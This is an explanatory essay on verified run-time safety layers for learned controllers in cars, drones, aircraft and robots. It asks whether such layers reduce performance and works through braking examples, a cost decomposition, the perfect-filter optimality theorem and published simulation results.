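# Whether a verified safety layer costs a learned controller capability when the two are designed together

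## What a verified safety layer does and why it is thought to cost capability

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as how far to move a rudder or how hard to brake. Traditionally, engineers wrote controllers as explicit formulas and analysed them on paper. A learned controller is usually a neural network that a training algorithm has adjusted over many simulated or real trials until it does its task well. Engineers generally cannot prove that such a network will never issue a command that wrecks the machine or hurts somebody.

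Testing alone is not enough to show that a controller is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) notes that commercial aviation reserves the term "extremely improbable" for events that happen about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

Engineers therefore often put a safety layer, a second piece of software simple enough to verify, between the learned controller and the machine. The layer lets the controller's commands through while the machine is out of danger and takes over when danger is near. Many people expect this to reduce capability, because the layer may make a car brake too early or a robot stop unnecessarily. Others reply that most of the loss comes from adding the layer to a controller designed without it, and that the loss shrinks or vanishes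 when the two are designed together.

### One control cycle

A digital controller works in cycles, often dozens or hundreds of them a second. In a self-driving car heading straight for a wall, each cycle starts with the sensors estimating the car's state, here its speed and its distance from the wall. The learned controller reads the state and proposes an action, such as continuing to accelerate. The safety layer sends this proposal, which would otherwise go straight to the motor, to a monitor that calculates whether the car could still stop in time if it accelerated for another fraction of a second.

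The engagement logic passes the proposal to the motor unchanged if the monitor's result shows that the car could still stop. Otherwise, it substitutes another command, often one from the backup controller, a much simpler program that in this example only has to brake. The engagement logic also contains the rule for hand-back, the return of control to the learned controller once the danger has passed. Then the sensors take a new reading and the cycle starts again.

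The safety layer consists of a monitor, engagement logic and a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues write the layer as one function that takes the current state and the main controller's desired input and returns the actual input to the machine. The actual input must keep the system within its safety constraints and, provided it does, should be as close as possible to the desired input. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides the layer into the same parts and reports that, in most existing designs, the monitor computes a single number, the safety margin, and the layer intervenes when that number falls below a threshold.

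The main controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A safety layer called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force had fitted less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did this without a model of the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues, who recount the case, see it as the same scheme as a safety layer around a neural network.

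### What "verified" means

A safety layer is verified if there is a proof that, under stated assumptions, it keeps the machine safe whatever the learned controller proposes. The proof covers the layer and a mathematical model of the machine, and it allows for any command from the neural network, including the worst one available. Verification therefore gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when they retrain or replace the controller.

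Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped originate such layers, explains the logic with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting routine that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one, bubble sort. A small trusted wrapper lets the fast routine rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast routine finishes late or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast routine is, even a person sorting by hand, and bubble sort sets the minimum performance.

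Control is harder to monitor than sorting because a monitor often cannot determine whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only that the command leads to a state from which the simple controller can still recover. The layer rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows all others, even when it cannot verify that they are right.

The layer's safety guarantee therefore depends on its assumptions. Sha's assumptions concern the computer. Faults in the unverified software must not corrupt the simple controller, which must run on time and work correctly despite every fault the analysis allows for. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and control, adds that the layer needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. Hobbs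 and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model of the machine are invalid once the real system departs from it significantly, and they do not present the layer as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

### From Simplex to safety filters

The idea predates learned controllers. In the 1990s a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted a way to change the software in factories and defence systems without shutting them down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had taken the whole process down. The group's solution, the Simplex architecture, ran new software under the supervision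 of a trusted "safety unit" that could take over the equipment. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug they liked. The group reported that these changes could improve the balancing but never degrade it.

Sha generalised the scheme in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's favourite example was an aircraft already in service, the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. Sha writes that, to benefit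 from both, the aircraft under its normal controller should stay within the region where the secondary one can keep it stable. This condition already raises the dispute over capability, because it restricts the better controller to the region that the simpler one can handle.

Other fields developed similar designs under other names. Aerospace engineers call them run time assurance, control theorists call them safety filters, and researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, often call them shields. These terms overlap. Hobbs and colleagues use "shield" for a run time assurance mechanism that operates during training. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, reserve it for layers that designers compute on a simplified, finite version of the problem, and use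 "safety filter" for those that work on the original, usually continuous, states. Even that distinction is becoming less clear, since *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) constructs a safety filter for rules about the order and timing of events, which are more usual for shields.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) review these methods in *The Safety Filter* and find that they share a modular structure despite their apparent variety. Each has a safety check, a rule for when to intervene, and a safe fallback.

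The original scheme is also still in use. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) argues that data-driven controllers in open environments need provable protection at run time because they often lack formal guarantees. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a run-time layer for vehicles and robots that incorporate large pretrained models. The layer keeps the Simplex name and structure, with a learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a switch.

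### Safe now and able to stay safe

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet violated any rule, but no action open to it will prevent the crash. They use the example to distinguish obeying a safety rule now from being able to keep obeying it. A safety layer that checked only for collisions would intervene too late to prevent one.

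The monitor needs a description of the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. Control theorists also call this set the viability kernel or the maximal controlled-invariant set. If the car is moving at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its state is in the largest safe set if the wall is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second, with a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 25 metres.

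A real layer seldom permits all of that set. Suppose the engineers could verify the backup controller only for gentle braking, at 4 metres per second squared, because they had no reliable model of the tyres under harder braking. The layer must then step in 50 metres from the wall, because the backup needs that distance to stop. The states and actions that a layer permits are its envelope. Here the envelope excludes every position between 25 and 50 metres from the wall at that speed, although a car braking hard could still stop in time. At 30 metres, hard braking could stop a car travelling at nearly 22 metres per second, but the layer allows only about 15.5. A learned controller that had mastered late, hard braking could not use that skill.

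A safety layer's permissiveness is how much of the largest safe set it leaves open, and a weak backup controller reduces permissiveness without reducing safety. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proves a general theorem whose safety guarantee holds for any fallback policy, provided that the monitor accurately predicts whether the fallback will succeed. With an accurate monitor, a clumsy backup is therefore as safe as a skilful one, but it can rescue the machine from fewer states, so the layer must keep the machine within a smaller set. Computing safe sets in advance can reduce permissiveness further. The methods scale badly, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the resulting sets may be much smaller than the largest safe set.

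### Who expects a cost, and why

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois teaching slides that draws on Sha's work, labels the complex half of the system "better performance, but less reliable" and the simple half "highly reliable, but lower performance". By that description, the system performs worse whenever the simple backup controller is running, so some loss of performance looks unavoidable.

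Reinforcement learning researchers also worry that a safety layer limits what a controller can learn. Oh and colleagues report a common understanding that hard constraints during training interfere with learning and limit the final result, though they reject this view. One paper they cite for it, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, studies layers that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which may not be the best safe one. If a learned controller steers slightly to the left of an obstacle's centre, the smallest correction sends the car round the left side, even where the right side is a much better route. Gros and colleagues show that a policy trained without accounting for the correction can be suboptimal once the correction applies, and that the correction can also bias learning. They also give changes to the learning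 algorithms that fix the problem. Their result therefore counts against combining a controller and a safety layer carelessly, but gives little support to the broader claim that safety constraints must hold a learner back by more than the constraints themselves require.

Researchers in run time assurance take nearly the opposite view and see the separation of layer and controller as the main attraction. Hobbs and colleagues want the assurance mechanism to be "entirely agnostic" to the structure of the main controller, and say that the approach lets a designer "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, likewise note that objectives and safety constraints often conflict, and offer a modular filter that can enhance any controller. This modularity helps verification, because one proof covers every controller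 used with the layer, but its benefit for performance is less clear. A layer that stays as close as it can to the desired input at each instant may still perform poorly over time, because a long run of small corrections can take the machine to a state its controller never planned to reach.

Advocates of joint design start from that weakness. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that the usual filter, attached to a finished network with fixed, hand-tuned settings, often fails to adapt to the controller and makes the combined system too cautious. Oh and colleagues take an intermediate position. They prove that training behind a perfect filter, one that changes an action if and only if the action would take the system out of the largest safe set, does not reduce long-run performance relative to the best safe controller. They conclude that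 designers can build the layer once and reuse it unchanged for any number of tasks.

The disagreement is over whether the controller or the layer has to adapt. If verified layers come close to the perfect filter, the controller only needs to learn to work within their limits. If they fall well short, as the gently braking car does, training the controller cannot recover the states the layer forbids, and any improvement has to come from changing the layer.

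### Four degrees of joint design

People use "designed together" for quite different procedures, and evidence for one does not apply to the others. The procedures differ in whether the designers hold the safety layer or the controller fixed while they adjust the other.

When a safety layer is added after the controller is trained, neither part adapts to the other. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat the neural network as untrustworthy by definition and isolate it from the software that contains the monitor and a simple backup controller. In their first experiment, on a pole that a rotating arm keeps upright, the monitor relies on an estimate of the region from which the backup controller can restore balance. That region depends on the pendulum and the backup controller, so engineers can replace the network freely, but the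 network has had no chance to learn where the region's boundary lies. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which controllers that did not account for their filter kept proposing unsafe actions, which triggered repeated overrides and made the machine oscillate. Nesti and colleagues also caution that alternating between two controllers can cause instability, and that delays between the two halves of the system can reduce how much it uses the network.

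Designers can train a controller through a fixed safety layer by finishing the layer first, then passing every action the controller proposes in training through it. The layer's interventions are then part of the controller's training environment, so it learns to act with them before deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes the resulting policies as ones that "cooperate with the filter", choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. If the layer was already verified, its proof still applies because it holds for every controller, and the size of the envelope does not change.

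Engineers can also adapt the layer to the controller, watching what the controller does and adjusting margins, thresholds or the conditions for hand-back to suit it. Sha and colleagues described an early form of this. They expected a new component to start out under detailed safety checks that might slow the system, and expected operators to relax some of those checks as the risk from the component fell. The guarantee still holds after such a change if the proof already covers the new setting. If the setting looks acceptable only because this controller has behaved well so far, the layer is no longer guaranteed to work whatever the learned controller proposes.

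In the closest coupling, the layer and the controller are optimised together. Zhao and colleagues keep the layer verified during training by letting only part of it change. Their layer uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive inside a known safe set and zero at its edge. The layer limits how fast that value may fall, and the limit tightens as the machine nears the edge. Conventional designs fix the limit by hand, and a strict choice makes the machine slow down long before it needs to. Zhao and colleagues instead train a neural network to set the limit alongside the controller, but require the permitted rate of fall to be zero at the edge. Their proof that the machine never leaves the safe set depends on that requirement, on a valid barrier function to start from and on there always being some permitted action. It holds whatever the network learns elsewhere. In a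 simulation of a very simple vehicle, the jointly trained versions violated no constraints and had a lower average cost than a filter with fixed settings. That cost mainly measures how far the output strays from a reference command, so it reflects unneeded interference more than success at a demanding task.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) gives a more vivid example, also in simulation. Before the controller and filter were optimised together, many paths that should have led around obstacles to a target stayed safe but stopped elsewhere, some of them at the edge of an obstacle, where the controller and filter counteracted each other. After joint optimisation, paths from the same starting points reached the target and still avoided every obstacle.

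Training a safety layer and a controller together does not by itself produce a verified layer. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter, a backup controller and a task controller in one loop, with separate objectives so that safety and reward do not compete inside the task controller. But its theoretical result assumes a perfect filter, and the trained filter only approximates one, so the result gives no guarantee for the system that runs on the robot.

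## Compare the pair with the best safe controller

Whether a safety layer reduces a controller's capability depends on the comparison. The same controller and layer will nearly always perform worse than a controller that ignores danger, but may perform as well as the best controller that never fails. Anyone who builds or judges such a pair should therefore choose the comparison before asking where performance was lost.

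### Four runs at the same wall

A vehicle is 100 metres from a wall and moving at its top speed of 10 metres per second. Its task is to reach the wall as soon as possible, but touching the wall at any speed above zero counts as a failure. The brakes can slow the vehicle at 5 metres per second squared.

A controller that ignores the wall covers the 100 metres in 10 seconds and crashes at full speed. The best safe controller travels at full speed for 90 metres, which takes 9 seconds, and brakes over the last 10 metres, because its stopping distance is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. Braking takes 2 seconds, so the run takes 11 seconds.

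If we add a layer that assumes and uses braking of only 2.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 20 metres and 4 seconds to stop from full speed. The fastest run the layer permits takes 12 seconds, with 8 seconds at full speed over the first 80 metres and 4 seconds of braking. At 10 metres from the wall, the layer allows about 7.1 metres per second, while under the best safe controller the vehicle is still travelling at 10.

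Suppose the layer also engages once when there is no danger, and its engagement logic waits a fixed time before handing back control. For simplicity, we count slowing down, waiting and returning to speed as a single 3-second hold. The run now takes 15 seconds.

That is 50 per cent longer than the run that ends in a crash, 36 per cent longer than the best safe run, and 25 per cent longer than the best run the layer permits. The 50 per cent figure overstates the delay caused by the safety layer, because a fifth of that 5-second gap comes from avoiding the wall.

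### Splitting the gap into three costs

The total gap splits into three losses, each with its own remedy. F is the best performance of any unrestricted controller, S is the best of any controller that never fails, E is the best of any controller that stays inside the layer's envelope, and P is the performance of the actual controller running behind the actual layer. All four must refer to the same task and starting states. In the example, performance is negative travel time, so higher is better.

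| Cost | Formula | In the example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the requirement | F − S | 11 − 10 = 1 second | A better machine or an easier task |
| Cost of the envelope | S − E | 12 − 11 = 1 second | A proof that covers more states and actions |
| Cost of mismatch | E − P | 15 − 12 = 3 seconds | Training through the layer, or better rules for engagement and hand-back |

The three add up to F − P, the whole 5 seconds. None of them can be negative if the layer works, because every controller that stays inside a valid envelope is safe, and every safe controller is one of the unrestricted ones. If the layer is faulty and lets fatal actions through, E can exceed S. The envelope's share of the gap, S − E, is then negative, and the apparent gain in performance comes from risks that no safe controller may take.

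No software can remove the time the requirement adds. Brakes twice as strong would cut it to half a second, since the vehicle could then stop in 5 metres and finish in 10.5 seconds. The performance lost to the envelope depends on what engineers can prove about the backup controller and the machine, and retraining the learned controller does not change it.

Mismatch lowers the performance of the pair, and the learned controller is not always at fault. In the example, the 3 seconds are lost to a false alarm and a slow hand-back, both of which come from the layer. If the controller sets off the alarm by driving in a certain way, such as swerving habitually, training through the layer could teach it to stop. If the alarm goes off at random, only a change to the layer will help.

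### Comparing a controller with itself

Engineers often do something simpler and run one controller with and without the layer. A theorem in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) covers this comparison. It concerns a controller's return, meaning the expected sum of its rewards when each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. The return with the filter is at least the return without it, minus

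√2 · γ · A · √δ / (1 − γ)²

Here A is the most that a single action can raise or lower the expected return compared with the controller's usual choice, and δ limits how far the filter can shift the controller's choice of actions in any state. So a filter that barely changes the controller's behaviour cannot change its return much.

The bound is loose in practice. With γ = 0.99, a common value, the factor multiplying A and √δ is about 14,000, so the theorem guarantees little unless the filter changes almost nothing. The bound also measures loss against an unfiltered controller, which may get part of its return from actions that no safe controller could take, as with the vehicle that reaches the wall in 10 seconds. The measured loss then includes some return that the safety requirement itself rules out, and the result doesn't show how much.

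A cleaner measurement needs S, the performance of the best safe controller, which researchers can compute only for small problems. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation*, Wang, Dhande and Bansal (2024) computed it for a simulated boat in a current, using a grid of 70 by 70 positions. The boat had two seconds to get close to a goal and stay close, without touching two obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. They compared the best safe controller with a planner that samples many possible routes and has a safety filter added.

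From 100 random starting points, the best safe controller and the filtered planner both stayed safe every time, but the filtered planner's accumulated distance to the goal was 23 per cent higher on average. Without the filter, the same planner stayed safe in only 19 of the 100 runs. Because the filter also relied on a computed safe set, the envelope should account for little of the 23 per cent, and most of it comes from mismatch.

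Wang and colleagues attribute most of that mismatch to the planner rather than the filter, because the planner settles for a route that is better than similar routes but may not be the best overall. From one start, it committed early to a poor route and never recovered, both with and without the filter. The filtered run scored 4.95, against 3.51 for the best safe controller, where lower is better. A better planner with the same filter could have come closer to the best safe controller.

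In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference between two controllers for a simulated robot arm carrying a heavy load past an obstacle. One controller accounted for the safe set while planning each movement. The other planned without it, and a filter corrected the result. They tested five planning horizons, the number of steps the controller plans ahead. At four of them, the first controller kept the arm closer to its target on average, by between 0.6 and 2.8 centimetres. At the longest horizon, the filtered controller was closer by 1.2 centimetres. These differences are slight compared with the run-to-run variation of around 5 centimetres.

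The arm is weaker evidence than the boat, however. Both controllers relied on a neural network's approximation of the safe set, and both failed in 10 to 20 per cent of runs. The averages cover only the runs without a collision. They therefore compare two approximately safe controllers and don't show how far either is from the best safe one.

### The theorem on perfect filters

Oh and colleagues' theorem on training behind a perfect filter shows that two of the three losses in capability can disappear together. The loss from the safety requirement itself remains, because the theorem uses the best safe controller as its baseline. With a perfect filter, the vehicle in the example could get down to 11 seconds but not to 10.

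The definitions are strict. A controller counts as safe only if the probability that it ever fails is exactly zero. This excludes a common approach in reinforcement learning, which gives the learner a budget of expected violations and so permits rare disasters. In any state of the largest safe set, an action is safe if every next state that could follow it also lies in that set. A filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action that the machine will carry out, φ(s, a). It is perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of the largest safe set:

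1. Whatever the controller proposes, φ(s, a) is a safe action.
2. If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. A perfect filter may substitute the nearest safe action, the most cautious one or an arbitrary one, and the theorem holds in every case.

The learner experiences only the results of the filtered actions. Oh and colleagues call this filtered world "bubble-wrapped" and make three claims about it.

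The first is safe learning. The machine never leaves the largest safe set during training, whatever the algorithm tries.

Convergence comes next. If a learning algorithm provably converges on ordinary problems of this type, it also converges on the filtered version.

The last claim is about optimality. If the trained controller's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered world, then the return of the controller and filter together is within ε of the best safe controller's in the real world. As training shrinks ε towards zero, the pair's performance approaches S.

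### Why the two optimal values coincide

Safe learning follows directly from the definition. Training starts inside the largest safe set, and each filtered action leads to another state inside it.

The proof of convergence relies on the filtered world being an ordinary learning problem. The filter is a fixed rule, so the same state and proposal always lead to the same range of outcomes, and rewards stay bounded. An existing convergence proof therefore still applies when the filtered outcomes replace the original ones, provided that its other conditions hold, which usually require the learner to keep trying every relevant state and action.

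The best filtered controller and the best safe controller perform equally well. By condition 2, the filter leaves every safe controller unchanged, so the best filtered controller performs at least as well as the best safe one. By condition 1, the filter makes every controller safe, so no filtered controller can perform better than the best safe one.

The formal version uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the state that follows. In the filtered world the equation is

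V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · mean V(s′)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state after the filtered action. For the best safe controller it is

V(s) = the largest value, over safe actions a only, of r(s, a) + γ · mean V(s′)

As a ranges over all possible proposals, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions, so both equations optimize over the same set. Because γ is below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so V is the same function in both.

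Two earlier papers proved related results. Wang, Dhande and Bansal proved a similar equality for machines without randomness and tasks of fixed length. They showed that replacing the rule "never enter a forbidden state" with the rule "at each moment, choose only among actions that keep safety achievable" does not change the best attainable performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner behind a layer that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest permitted one has the same optimal value as a learner restricted to permitted actions.

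The result of Markgraf and colleagues matters more to most builders because it holds even when the layer permits only some of the safe actions. Training through a layer with a small envelope can at best reach E, the optimum for that envelope. In the wall example, ideal training behind the gently braking layer would cut the run from 15 seconds to 12, provided the controller can learn to avoid the false alarm, but could never cut it to 11. Oh and colleagues also assume that the envelope is the largest safe set, so E equals S and the envelope causes no loss of performance.

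### Testing the assumptions

To build a perfect filter, engineers must know exactly where the largest safe set ends. The standard exact method works through a grid of states and, according to Oh and colleagues, does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. The robot arm above has fourteen (seven joint positions and seven joint speeds), so its designers used a neural network instead and lost the formal guarantee. Any system larger than a textbook problem will probably have an imperfect filter, in which case the theorem holds only for the envelope the engineers managed to verify.

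Designers have started to quantify how imperfect a safety layer is. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) samples possible future command sequences at each step and overrides the controller only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how unlikely, with 0 corresponding to the least restrictive filter. A builder can use such a number to compare layers, but it measures needless refusals, not lost performance. A needless refusal that would be harmless in an open field can greatly reduce performance in front of the only doorway.

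Requiring certainty also limits which machines have a largest safe set at all. An action is safe only if *every* possible outcome is safe. If the model allows gusts of unlimited strength, however rare, there may be no state from which an aircraft is certain never to crash. Engineers normally limit the disturbances in the model, and the proof then covers only gusts below that limit.

The theorem also assumes that the filter and the controller have access to the true state, but real machines have to estimate it. If the vehicle measures its distance from the wall only to within 2 metres, the layer must brake as if the wall were 2 metres closer than the reading. It will then block some safe actions, which violates condition 2 and adds to the capability lost to the envelope. If the layer instead treats the reading as exact, it may allow an unsafe action, which violates condition 1.

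Dynamics must be stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same range of outcomes. Worn brakes, a wet road or a heavier load break this assumption. In a hardware trial, the robot arm carried 7.5 kilograms although its safe set was based on 6.8. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues report that this small mismatch did not affect performance, but the trial had only ten runs, two of which failed, so it could not have detected a modest effect. The assumption also fails when other people or machines change their behaviour over time. The single-agent proof does not directly cover an opponent who adapts, though *Turning Safety into Competence* extends it to competitive games.

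The filter must also be stationary, and many practical layers are not. A layer that keeps control for 3 seconds after each engagement treats the same state and proposal differently depending on how long ago it engaged. Designers can make this layer stationary by adding the timer to the state and showing it to the controller. The filter is still not perfect, because it overrides safe proposals during the hold.

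Finally, every episode must start in the largest safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that this assumption is necessary, because from any state outside the set, every fixed control policy has some chance of eventually failing. Designers can choose the starting states in training, but in service somebody may switch the system on when the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall, moving at 10 metres per second and needing 10 metres to stop. The layer can then reduce the speed of the crash, but neither the safety guarantee nor the performance guarantee applies.

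### What happens before the limit

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem describes only where training ends up. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to later work. A filter could speed up learning by preventing useless crashes or slow it down by hiding information, and the proof is consistent with either.

The limits of the learning algorithms also apply to the convergence claim. Oh and colleagues cite convergence proofs for methods including tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action. A robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings needs neural networks instead, and Markgraf and colleagues caution that learners in continuous problems rarely find an optimal policy. A theorem about the optimum is therefore a limited guide to what a particular training run will produce.

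Markgraf and colleagues identify one way a layer can stall learning, which they call action aliasing. Many algorithms train an actor network, which proposes actions, and a critic network, which estimates how good each proposal is. The actor improves by moving towards proposals that the critic rates more highly. If the layer replaces a whole range of unsafe proposals with the same safe action, they all earn the same reward, and an accurate critic rates them equally. The actor then gets no signal that some of them are closer to being safe than others.

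They illustrate this with a single state from a task in which a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, must keep its balance. Without a safety layer, the actor reached the best action, which was also safe, in 50 updates. When the layer was treated as part of the environment, the actor's proposals never reached the safe region in 50 updates, and even after the layer corrected them, the action was not the best safe one. The best action had not changed, but the learner did not reach it, and the difference would appear as a loss of capability from mismatch.

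### Controllers trained without the filter

Oh and colleagues write that the controller can be "entirely agnostic" to the filter, meaning that the learning algorithm needs no description of the filter and no extra reward term. But the filter must still process every action during training, and the same filter must run in deployment. The theorem therefore doesn't cover adding a filter, even a perfect one, to a controller trained without it.

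The controller that ignores the wall would lose nothing behind a perfect filter, because driving flat out until the filter brakes is the best safe run. Losses arise when the controller has a choice to make, such as which side of an obstacle to pass. Gros and colleagues describe the size of the loss as "problem-dependent" and do not estimate it.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) measures a related effect in simulations of a small drone flying past two spherical obstacles to a goal 14 metres away. A simple, fixed controller steered the drone without taking account of the obstacles, and a conventional filter made the smallest correction that satisfied its safety condition at each step. The squared sizes of the corrections added up to 218.0 over the flight, compared with 74.4 for the best flight the researchers could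 find by planning the whole route in advance.

They then built a filter that also estimates how much later correction each action will require. It kept the same hard safety condition and needed 93.6 on that flight. Over 100 other starting conditions, it roughly halved the average correction, from 200.5 to 101.3. Both filters brought the drone safely to its goal every time, so the new filter reduced the effort of correcting the controller, but the study does not show that the drone did its task any better.

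The first step of the flight shows where the saving came from. The controller's opening command satisfied the safety condition, so the conventional filter let it pass. The filter that looked ahead changed the command slightly and so avoided larger corrections near the obstacle. A perfect filter could not have done this, because under condition 2 it must leave every safe action alone. This restriction helps a controller that learns behind the filter, since the controller can learn to turn early by itself. A fixed controller cannot learn, so it can do better with a layer that intervenes earlier than safety requires. The best layer for a finished controller may therefore differ from the best layer to train behind.

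### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. The robot was a small car with two separately driven wheels. In the task called Goal, it had to reach a fixed point inside a square wall without touching the wall or any of four pillars. In Circle, it had to follow the edge of a circle as fast as possible without crossing the surrounding wall. Speed and safety conflict more directly in Circle, because driving for more reward makes the car more likely to hit the wall.

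The car's sensors supplied 72 readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute an exact safe set. The researchers therefore trained two neural networks in advance, one as a fallback policy meant to keep the car safe and one to estimate how safe each situation is. They built two filters from these networks.

The value-based filter looked up the estimated safety of the current situation and handed control to the fallback if the estimate was below a threshold. The researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. The rollout-based filter instead simulated taking the proposed action and then letting the fallback drive for up to 100 steps. It accepted the action only if the simulated car came almost to a standstill without a violation.

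Both filters were used with soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm. One baseline used the same algorithm without a filter and ended the episode at each violation, which encourages caution indirectly because a car that has crashed receives no further reward. The other, constrained policy optimisation, tries to keep expected violations within a set limit. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

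The car committed no violations during training with the rollout-based filter, in either task or with any seed. It committed some with the value-based filter, whose estimate was imperfect, but fewer than under either baseline. Both filtered learners finished with returns at least as good as those of the baselines. In Goal, they did about as well as the unfiltered learner. In Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter learned faster than all the others and finished with a clearly higher return. Constrained policy optimisation did much worse within the allotted steps. With more training, it matched the others in Goal but stayed below the rollout-based result in Circle.

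These results count against the belief that filtering must hold a learner back. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because neither filter is perfect. The value-based filter lets some fatal actions through. The rollout-based filter blocks any action from which its fallback cannot stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better fallback could. The researchers also did not know S, the best safe performance, in either task, so they could show that the filtered learners matched other learners, but not how close any of them came to the best safe controller. The higher return in Circle could come from a larger envelope, faster learning or both.

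The comparison is also uneven in some ways. Constrained policy optimisation used a smaller network, with 64 units in each of two layers against 256 for the other methods, so its poor results may partly reflect the network's size. The fallback policy was trained separately for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as the task controllers had. The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task controllers. Reusing the filter would spread the fallback's training over many tasks, but a builder with a single task should include those steps in the total.

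The most important limit concerns the rollout-based filter, which had no violations. Its guarantee depends on the walls and pillars being fixed, so that a stationary car stays safe forever. The filter therefore only had to find a way to stop. The fallback network's training did not aim at stopping, but the network learned to slow down near obstacles or to turn on the spot until they were out of view.

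An aeroplane cannot stop to stay safe, because it falls if it stops moving forward. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe either. The filter's definition also allows the simulated escape to end in a set of states that the machine can stay within. For an aeroplane, this might be a level turn at a safe height, which it could hold until it ran out of fuel. Engineers would have to prove that the turn is safe in wind and near terrain, and the filter would have to refuse every action from which the aircraft could not reach the turn in time. The aeroplane's envelope might then be much smaller than the car's, and the Safety Gymnasium results do not indicate how much that would reduce performance.

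## Make the envelope as large as can be proved

Training cannot recover performance that the envelope rules out, so a builder should settle the envelope first. It should exclude as few states as possible where a rescue exists but has not been proved.

### What a braking margin costs

A vehicle is 10 metres from a wall, and its brakes can really slow it at 5 metres per second squared. It can travel at 10 metres per second and still stop, because 10²/(2 × 5) = 10. Suppose, though, that engineers can guarantee only 4 metres per second squared, and that the layer takes 0.2 seconds to react. At speed v, the vehicle covers 0.2v metres before the brakes act and v²/8 metres afterwards. The highest speed the layer can allow is the solution of

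v²/8 + 0.2v = 10

which is about 8.2 metres per second, 18 per cent below what the vehicle can really manage.

The two causes are easier to separate as distances. The vehicle can actually stop from 10 metres per second in 10 metres. Assuming only the guaranteed braking raises that to 12.5 metres, and the delay adds another 2. The cautious braking figure therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 4.5 extra metres.

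Whether the 2.5 metres can be avoided depends on where the lower figure came from. If the road is sometimes wet and the layer cannot detect when, a vehicle that relied on 5 would sometimes hit the wall, so even the best safe controller would have to plan for 4. Control theorists call the set of states that remain safe under the worst permitted conditions the maximal robust safe set, and it is the fair benchmark here. But if the backup controller never brakes hard, or the engineers apply the wet-road figure on roads they know to be dry, better engineering can remove the loss. Guaranteeing 5 on dry roads would raise the limit to about 9 metres per second with the same delay.

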